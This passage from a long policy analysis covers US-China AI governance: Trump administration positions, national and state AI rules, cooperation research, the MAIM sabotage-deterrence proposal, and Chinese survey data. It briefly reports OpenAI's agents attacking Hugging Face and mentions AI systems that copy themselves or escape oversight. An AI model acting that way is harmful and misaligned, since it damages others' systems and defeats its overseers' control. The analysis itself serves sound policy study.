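The argument that China would cheat on a treaty is a problem for people who also want the United States to use its lead to pause. If China keeps going, an American pause shortens the lead by the same number of months whether or not China had promised to stop. If the United States can accept the risk of stopping alone for six months, it can also accept a six-month treaty on which China cheats, and it gains if China complies. The threat of cheating is a better objection to pauses longer than the lead, or to a treaty that required the United States to give up something else, such as its export controls,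 or that made it less watchful.

Vice President JD Vance has the same fear about pauses in general. He has said that Americans who paused to work on safety could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Homeland Security News Wire. Scott Jennings, a conservative commentator, is more certain, saying in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026) that China is "not gonna slow down on anything". He offers no evidence for this, and his claim that China has "zero regulation" is false.

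### The Trump administration's reasoning

The administration claims that AI is a race with a winner. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan says American companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" to win (quoted in Mollenkamp, *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*). On this reasoning, a safety rule that slows American companies weakens national security, and officials have to weigh that harm against whatever harm the rule prevents.

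Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also expects winning to help address the technology's risks. He doesn't explain how. A sensible version of the idea is that a country with the best AI can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before an enemy exploits them, and is less likely to have to accept a rival's terms.

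But a lead protects only against dangers that come from the rival. The United States was already ahead when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a longer lead would not have stopped them. Trump's answer is partly that such dangers are exaggerated. He has called the industry's warnings "a hoax" and said that robots won't take over the world. He has also said that he is "not downplaying" the risks, and that AI will do far more good than bad. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, he said his administration was weighing controls, according to *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

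Trump relies on existing law and on himself to deal with the dangers that remain. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote before meeting Xi in September, referring to the Department of Justice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Prosecutors can punish a person who uses AI to commit a crime, and the threat of punishment may deter others, but prosecutors are less useful against accidents. Trump also objects to international rules on grounds of sovereignty. He told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, The Conversation notes, and he repeated his opposition to global regulation in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

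His officials don't all agree with him. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could seriously disrupt American banks, and he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later got Trump to sign a scaled-back version. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as often pushing for more scrutiny, while Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia urge lighter oversight.

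Bessent also leaves room for some cooperation. In a speech on November 10th, he said the two countries would keep competing and should have "no illusions" about their differences, but that he expected them to share good practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Talk of a race is also a poor guide to what American politicians believe about safety. Mollenkamp found that Republicans cite the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power, while Democrats cite it to argue for tighter chip export controls. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told her that the race narrative is "used to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

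### Reasons to regulate anyway

Bessent's worry about the banks illustrates the most optimistic unilateral argument. He wanted more oversight of American models even without a promise from China, because a cyberattack on American banks would be a disaster for the Treasury whoever caused it. If Chinese officials have a similar worry about Chinese banks, both governments will restrain their own companies without an agreement.

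There is some evidence that both countries have their own reasons to want safe AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes both as wanting the best commercial models while fearing that those models will create security threats they can't manage. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks China has a real incentive to support good practice on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. The same contributor also expects Beijing to speed up the use of AI agents, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

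That combination is the main problem with the argument. A government's own interests give it a reason to regulate, but not necessarily to regulate the things that endanger everyone else. For example, a rule that stops a chatbot from criticising the Chinese Communist Party does not stop it from helping a foreign terrorist. China updated its AI safety governance framework on September 14th to reduce the risk of AI being used against its political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also reports that the safeguards are not meant to hold back companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, and that Beijing has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown.

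China's approach to acting alone combines national rules with technological self-reliance. Xi is spending heavily to produce every layer of the technology at home, and NDTV reports that China has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry. MLex links this effort to China's reduced urgency about getting relief from American chip controls. Self-reliance makes China more secure against being cut off by Washington, but it has no direct effect on whether a Chinese model escapes its developers' control. It also makes the American lead harder to preserve, because threats to withhold chips matter less if China makes its own.

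Chinese leaders don't say that national rules are enough to make AI safe. Xi asks Trump to coordinate on AI whenever they meet, so China is more unilateral in its policy than in its diplomacy.

### What national measures can reach

The strongest American action so far came in June 2026, when the White House blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It used export control law, since no federal statute deals specifically with AI safety. The episode showed that a government can stop one of its own companies very quickly. But the action was improvised, and it left other developers with little idea of what would get their models blocked.

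The executive order that Trump signed the same month is much weaker. It was meant to reduce the cybersecurity risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but it lets companies decide whether the government reviews their models. The Straits Times calls it "largely toothless". The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Courts can't enforce the accord, and it doesn't cover companies that didn't sign.

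Some US state laws place binding requirements on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws make it harder for a company to hide a failure, but neither requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model. A state can also apply its law to a foreign company that does business there, but it has little power to enforce that law against one that doesn't.

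China's rules on AI services are stricter in some ways but have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to control what their systems produce and to submit services that could influence public opinion for a security assessment. Further rules for services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. But the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory. Much of China's guidance on AI risk is weaker still. Gizmodo's *Trump says he discussed standard AI safety guardrails with Xi* described China's risk-reduction measures in May as optional.

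National restrictions may also not work for long. Anthropic and the Trump administration at first tried to restrict access to Claude Mythos, an earlier model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them before long, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, warned that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope".

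## The case for limited cooperation, deterrence or parallel rules

If China is close to building its own Mythos, American rules cannot make that model safe, and a treaty that could do so might take years to negotiate. Supporters of the limited-cooperation view look for ways to reduce the danger in the meantime, or without any treaty. Some want scientists and officials from the two countries to work together on a few subjects. Others expect each government to restrain the other by threatening to sabotage its most dangerous projects. Still others would rely on similar national laws and on standards agreed between the United States and its allies.

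Whether these people support "cooperation" depends on what the word covers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use it for two activities. One is coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024. The other is collaboration, in which parties work jointly on a goal, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested a model together. By this definition, two governments that pass similar laws are cooperating only if they agreed with each other to do so.

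### Research that rivals can share

Working with a rival on safety can make the rival stronger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it safer but also more capable. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge research areas by four risks. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

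| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
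| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident, look safest to cooperate on because they mostly record what both countries already know. Verification research also reveals little, since a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a country could hide a flaw in a jointly built system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws.

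Cooperating on evaluations is riskier because evaluators look for ways to get a model's best performance, and those methods, such as telling it to "think step by step", can improve the model. Tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks can also require specialist knowledge that a government wouldn't want to share. Sharing infrastructure is risky because people could use a computing cluster built for safety research to develop something dangerous.

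The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, which also limits how much they can improve safety. A government worried about foreign models would probably learn more from joint tests of dangerous capabilities, which are harder to share.

Sharing safety technology with an enemy has a good Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself without permission might also benefit both sides and be shareable without revealing sensitive information.

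American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it stayed ahead in the years the data cover. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, however. The data also exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they can't show whether these collaborations have survived more recent political tension.

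Joint research clearly counts as cooperation. However, a survey respondent who thinks it would help, but that each country could manage without it, should still answer that AI can be safe without cooperation.

### What the two countries already agree on

To find promising subjects for talks, Siddiqui and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap between the countries on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion.

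| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little openness with users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and other groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that people can't explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
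| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is about ordinary product safety. The overlap is only moderate on "dangerous capabilities", which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that evade human control. A 2024 Chinese draft standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped this. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemical content, but grouped it with gambling and pornography as a violation of the law. Some Chinese documents also raised concerns about systems that copy themselves or escape oversight, though American ones discussed this far more. The weak overlap on computing power is a bad sign for a joint limit on development, which would probably have to control computing power.

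Siddiqui and colleagues would divide the subjects among different groups. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals, and technical bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products. Companies would cooperate on labelling AI-generated content, and academics would discuss newer ideas, such as rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. The researchers acknowledge that the subjects with the most common ground aren't necessarily the most valuable to discuss.

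Neither study claims that such contacts would be enough to make AI safe, though the contacts are more likely to be enough if neither country is yet determined to race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", and that an American rush to build it first could provoke China to race. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others. If they are wrong about China, talks about product reliability would do very little to slow it down.

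### Deterrence by sabotage

People who expect a race have proposed using threats to restrain it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it with roughly the following argument:

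1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and perhaps to defeat their nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises, so they would want to wreck the project before it succeeded.
3. They could do so, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
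4. Each state would expect its own bid for superintelligence to provoke sabotage, and would therefore hold back.

The sabotage would follow an "escalation ladder", starting with covert interference and moving to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. This would give the other state chances to back down. Sabotage would be justified once a state crossed a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously.

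The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM does not rest on retaliation. A state would attack before its rival finished the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese data centre would carry a much greater risk of war.

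In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the red lines for AI are unclear and that rivals have a limited view of each other's work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains why detection is difficult. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to follow this from a distance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make the threat.

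States may also have very little time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right about the danger, but poor visibility would still make deterrence less reliable.

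They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But everyone would notice an attack that shut down the American power grid, whereas AI companies automate their research gradually and in private, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act. This makes vagueness a bigger problem for MAIM than for the threat of nuclear retaliation.

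Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Developers can restore a saved version of a damaged model. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects with covert sabotage but did not halt them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation have a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its programme loses it, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. In an invented example, success is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage has a 90% chance of preventing it. Giving up is worth 0, while going ahead is worth 10 on average, before counting any further losses from an attack. The state would therefore do better to give up only if a successful attack caused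 losses of more than about 11 beyond the project itself. The wasted money might be enough, especially for cautious leaders. If not, MIRI thinks the rival would have to threaten other targets, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a determined rival. It could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defence, and a refusal to negotiate could reveal the rival's intentions. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, describing it as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance, though a government that attacked on bad intelligence might say the same.

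*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) supports the claim that the danger of war exists anyway. If the United States seemed likely to acquire powerful AI well before anyone else, its adversaries might fear for their countries' survival and be tempted to start a war to stop the United States from getting it. They might act on that fear even if they were wrong about what the technology would do.

MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, which conflicts with Aschenbrenner's wish to make laboratories much harder to steal from. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to sanctions and other penalties for stealing its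 models or attacking its AI infrastructure. A government that adopted both this policy and MAIM would threaten to punish China for the kind of sabotage it reserved the right to carry out itself.

MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would make deterrence more practical but would prevent advanced AI instead of stopping only the most threatening projects. Deterrence would then be a way to enforce the joint limit that supporters of cooperation want.

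In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty and is not cooperation, since each state only threatens the other. Anyone who thinks these threats are enough should say that AI can be safe without cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for more, including talks about red lines and mutual inspections, and call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Someone who thinks deterrence will work only if it leads to inspections could reasonably say that safe AI requires cooperation.

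### Similar rules in both countries

Parallel national rules would reduce the danger without either country threatening the other. In the earlier example of two countries with yearly risks of 2% and 10%, rules that halved both risks would lower the joint risk from 11.8% to about 6%, even if the governments had signed no agreement. Similar rules might also ease race pressure, because a company that has to test its models is less likely to fall behind if its foreign competitors have to test theirs.

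Companies have already made some parallel promises. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, joined the company safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese government did not join the statement that other governments signed there. Seventeen Chinese companies have also signed voluntary commitments organised by a state-linked institute. These commitments show that developers in both countries will accept similar language about safety, but not that they will keep their promises when doing so is expensive.

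Rules that look alike may also cover different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on licensing and registration, but Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, while China's registration system covered services that could mobilise public opinion. A developer that never released a very powerful model could have had to report it under the American rule but not register it under the Chinese one.

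Trump rescinded the order, which removed the American half of that comparison and illustrates another weakness. Either country can repeal a parallel rule without breaking a promise, and neither has a right to check whether the other enforces its own. In the example, the joint risk would hardly fall if only the safer country enforced its rules. Parallel rules therefore suit dangers that both governments already want to prevent, such as attacks on banks. They are much less likely to last if one government decides they are making it lose the race.

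Under Bucknall and colleagues' definition, parallel rules count as cooperation only if the governments agree to pursue a common goal. Many people who favour parallel rules may not see them as cooperation, so they could deny that safety requires cooperation while still believing that safety requires good conduct from China.

### Standards among allies

A coalition of allies is well suited to testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, because doing this work with China could expose sensitive knowledge. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, and a wider network of such institutes ran a trial of joint testing with software from Britain and Singapore. A coalition could also stop a company from escaping strict rules by moving to a friendly country.

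Few frontier developers are based outside the United States and China, so Britain or Japan would add more customers than developers to an American-led coalition. The coalition would influence Chinese companies mainly through access to its markets. If it admitted only models that met its standards, Chinese companies would have to comply to sell there. It would have less power over open-weight models, and almost none over systems that Chinese laboratories used only internally.

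China could also promote its own standards. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese organisations have pushed standards that favour them through an international body, largely on their own, and then used these rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception. This misuse still suggests that an allied standard would have more influence if China had helped to write it, which would be a form of cooperation.

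A coalition that excludes China is still international cooperation, so a survey about cooperation in general would count its supporters as favouring cooperation. Corvino and Li asked the Beijing students specifically about China and the United States, so anyone who thought an alliance of democracies was enough would have had to answer that AI can be safe without US-Chinese cooperation.

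## Survey evidence from China and other countries

Corvino and Li asked 1,028 of those students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". They found that 60.7% disagreed, 25.68% agreed, and 13.62% were neutral or uncertain. The summary at the top of their article misprints the first figure as "7 percent". No other published survey seems to have asked so directly whether safety depends on the two countries cooperating.

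The survey ran from April 18th to 20th, 2024, shortly before the two governments met in Geneva. Of the students, 510 were at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Corvino and Li recruited them on "Treehole", a pair of online platforms, each open only to current students of one of the universities, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each (about $0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. Checks on WeChat accounts and internet addresses kept out bots, outsiders and people trying to answer twice. About 60% of the respondents were men, which is also Corvino and Li's best guess for the two universities overall, though neither publishes the figure.

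A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true share who disagreed would probably be between 58% and 64%. But this sample wasn't random, because students chose whether to take part, and those who use a campus forum and will answer nine questions about AI may think differently from those who don't. Corvino and Li also warn against applying the results to China as a whole. Many graduates of these universities will become influential, so their opinions are worth knowing, but these graduates are a tiny and unusual part of the population.

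### What the students may have meant

Students who think AI will be dangerous whatever governments do should also disagree with the statement, so some of the 60.7% may be pessimistic about AI without particularly believing in cooperation.

Other answers suggest that pessimists were a minority. 80% of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and 7.49% disagreed. Since 60.7% rejected the statement about safety, at least 40.7% of all the students, or two-thirds of those who rejected it, must also have agreed that AI will do more good than harm.

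People who expect AI to do more good than harm may still think it is dangerous, just as most people think cars do more good than harm but still wear seat belts. A stricter test is to assume that the 17.32% of students who thought AI could eventually threaten the human race all rejected the statement purely out of pessimism. Even then, 43% of the sample would have rejected it for some other reason, well above the 26% who accepted it. This correction is probably too harsh, because someone who fears extinction may also believe that cooperation would prevent it.

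The statement also concerns what will happen, not what is possible. A student who believes that each country could make AI safe by itself, but that neither will, might disagree with the statement without thinking that cooperation is necessary. Corvino and Li asked only about this statement. A second one, such as "AI will be developed safely if China and the United States cooperate", would have helped, because students who rejected the first and accepted the second would clearly think that cooperation makes the difference.

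Students also had to decide what "cooperation" meant. Few can have meant a joint halt to development, since only 35.16% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43.29% opposed one. At least a quarter of all students therefore rejected the statement without supporting a pause. Some may have meant joint research or access to American chips.

It's also unclear which dangers the students had in mind. When they ranked the risks of AI, surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common first choice, at 26.64%. American cooperation seems unlikely to protect a student in Beijing from surveillance. Existential risk was the second most common first choice, but the same students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction. Chan says that fear of superhuman AI isn't part of Chinese tech culture, and most of these answers are consistent with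 that. Many students may have felt that hostility between the two countries makes any powerful technology more dangerous.

The result is decent evidence that most of the students saw a link between cooperation and safety. It is weaker evidence that they thought cooperation was strictly necessary, and it can't show which form of cooperation they wanted.

### Preference falsification

Preference falsification, or giving the answer that seems safe or approved instead of one's real opinion, is a common worry about surveys in authoritarian countries, where people may fear that the state will learn what they said. Corvino and Li thought their questions were mostly apolitical, with two exceptions. One asked whether the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 85.3% said it should. The other was the statement about cooperation. On both, the majority gave the answer that the government would prefer.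 The answers were anonymous, but students had to give a WeChat ID to get paid, and a nervous student might not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

The approved answer on cooperation is easy to guess. *GT Voice* (2026), a Global Times editorial from September 2026, calls Chinese-American collaboration on AI "not an option but an imperative" in its headline and says that no country can resolve the risks alone. The editorial is much newer than the survey, but the official position was already visible in 2024. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and discussed AI with President Biden the following month.

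Still, the pressure on this question was probably mild. A student who said that AI would be safe without the Americans would hardly have been defying the Communist Party. That answer could even sound patriotic, and a quarter of the students gave it. The majority would disappear only if about 11 in every 100 students, or more than one in six of those who disagreed, were hiding another view. That is possible, but students had little reason to hide their views when either answer was acceptable. It seems more likely that some repeated a familiar official line without thinking much about it, which would not make their answers dishonest.

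Researchers can use a list experiment to test whether respondents are hiding their views. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, then about 40% of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, though none had to say so directly. Corvino and Li asked their questions directly, so they couldn't measure how many students were hiding their views.

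The researchers also had nothing to compare the result with. A reader of *Survey*, their post about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how often Chinese respondents say that the government should regulate anything. The reply was that none of the Chinese surveys the researchers had looked through seemed to have asked this, perhaps because it is "a bit of a taboo". The cooperation question lacks a similar comparison. If 60% of the students would also have said that pandemics or the world economy can't be managed without American cooperation, the answer about AI would mostly reflect a general attitude to the United States. Corvino and Li point to an American poll in which 59% supported a US-Chinese ban on AI in drone warfare, but a person can support a ban without thinking that safety depends on it.

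### The seven-country experiment

A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, is less prone to preference falsification. Each choice combines several features, so no single answer reveals what a person thinks of any one of them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to study how people in seven countries want governments to deal with AI.

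The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults online in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. It set quotas for age, gender and education, and weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. In every pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both. The proposals differed in three ways:

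- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level. The instructions described national rules as set "by each country" and international ones as agreed "by many countries".

The table below gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. For example, British respondents were 22.2 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. "Unclear" marks effects too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

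| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of companies | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 (unclear) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 (unclear) | +1.6 (unclear) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (unclear) |

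Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences tend to reflect their country's competitive position. The same explanation is plausible for AI, because a national rule in Brazil or South Africa would reach very few frontier developers, while China and the United States can regulate the most important companies at home.

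Chinese respondents slightly preferred national rules, choosing national proposals roughly 52% of the time and international ones 48%. They cared much more about whether governments or companies were in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that a government-run proposal aimed at safety had about a 58% chance of winning in China if it was national and 54% if it was international. Every company-run proposal had less than a 50% chance. Most Chinese respondents therefore did not reject international rules outright, and would apparently prefer them to leaving the matter to technology firms.

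Chinese respondents stood out most on warfare. Across all seven countries, making a proposal international raised its chances by 5.0 points in warfare, compared with 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing, as the argument about harm crossing borders would predict. But Chinese respondents showed a strong preference for national rules in warfare, and Americans again showed no clear preference. There is therefore little public support for international rules on military AI in the two countries with the most advanced AI, although neither government needs its public's approval to negotiate them.

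The experiment has some ordinary weaknesses. An attention check told respondents to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources, and 31% of the Chinese respondents and 43.5% of the Americans failed it. The results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who failed, so careless answers probably don't explain the pattern. Online panels also tend to have too few people with little education, and weighting can't fully make up for people who never joined.

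### How the two Chinese results fit together

The students thought AI wouldn't be safe without cooperation, while the wider Chinese public preferred national rules. These results can be consistent, because the first is a belief about what safety depends on and the second is a preference about who should make the rules. Someone can think that China and the United States must share warnings and test results and still want Beijing to write the rules for Chinese companies, which is close to the limited-cooperation view.

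The two surveys also asked about different partners. Corvino and Li asked about the United States alone, while Lundgren and Tallberg's international option was an agreement among many countries. A Chinese respondent might welcome a deal between Xi and Trump but not want dozens of governments to help regulate Chinese AI.

Distrust of international institutions is a less convincing explanation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, found that Chinese respondents' confidence in the international order averaged 5.66 out of 7. Unless Lundgren and Tallberg's sample was very different, Chinese people can apparently have confidence in the international order and still want to keep control of AI at home.

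Support may also depend on what people have to give up. The students could endorse cooperation without giving anything up, but choosing international rules in the experiment meant rejecting national ones. Another Chinese survey, by the Beijing research organisation Center for Long-Term AI, found much less support for proposals that involved a sacrifice. According to Corvino and Li, 90.81% of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large AI models used in social services, but only 27.4% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a pause on all research into large models.

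The respondents and the dates differed too. The experiment covered adults of all ages and followed a year of trade conflict in which Washington restricted chips and Beijing restricted rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Education and status may explain less of the gap than one would expect. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference on national versus international rules between elite respondents, who had high education, high income and professional jobs, and people with none of these. But they didn't report this comparison for China alone, and professionals are a different group from students in Beijing. Nobody has put both questions to the same Chinese respondents, so it is impossible to say how much each difference matters. The wording alone could explain the gap, even if Chinese opinion did not change between 2024 and 2025.

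Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and Chinese respondents may do this more than most. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, they agreed fairly strongly (5.49 out of 7) that machines must never decide over life and death without human control, but they also rated a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention as appropriate (4.98 out of 7). Lundgren and Tallberg likewise noticed that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. A habit of agreeing would have pushed the students towards accepting that AI will be safe without cooperation, yet most of them rejected it, which is a reason to take their answer more seriously.

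### How Chinese people see their potential partner

No newer Chinese survey seems to have repeated Corvino and Li's question. Several have measured public opinion of the United States, which is more relevant to whether cooperation is possible than to whether it is necessary.

For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September 2025. Respondents rated 17 possible threats to China. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first, with about 60% calling the threat high or relatively high. Uncontrolled general or super-intelligent AI ranked 13th, with about 30%. Slightly more, about 34%, said the same of the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields.

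These respondents were far more worried about the United States than about losing control of AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such enmity makes a disaster more likely. In the CISS survey, 78.84% of respondents also thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, and only 14.88% thought it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. Someone with these views could easily agree that AI needs cooperation but doubt that the United States would ever offer it sincerely.

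Such attitudes can change quickly. Before asking about the United States, CISS gave some respondents news reports with different tones. Those who read nothing rated the country 40.67 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.27 after negative reports, 48.05 after positive ones and, oddly, 49.82 after neutral ones. If a few articles can move opinion this much, a survey held just after a friendly summit could produce very different results from one held during a trade dispute.

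The Carter Center, an American nonprofit, and Emory University found similar hostility when they surveyed 2,506 adults in China between October 2025 and January 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), which is based mainly on this survey, reports that the Chinese public has a negative opinion of the United States. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports from the same survey that 73% consider the United States a threat to China's national security. When asked for the best response to American restrictions on chips, 40% chose limiting rare earth exports, 35% investing more in Chinese chipmaking, 21% getting round the restrictions through other countries, and 4% negotiating directly.

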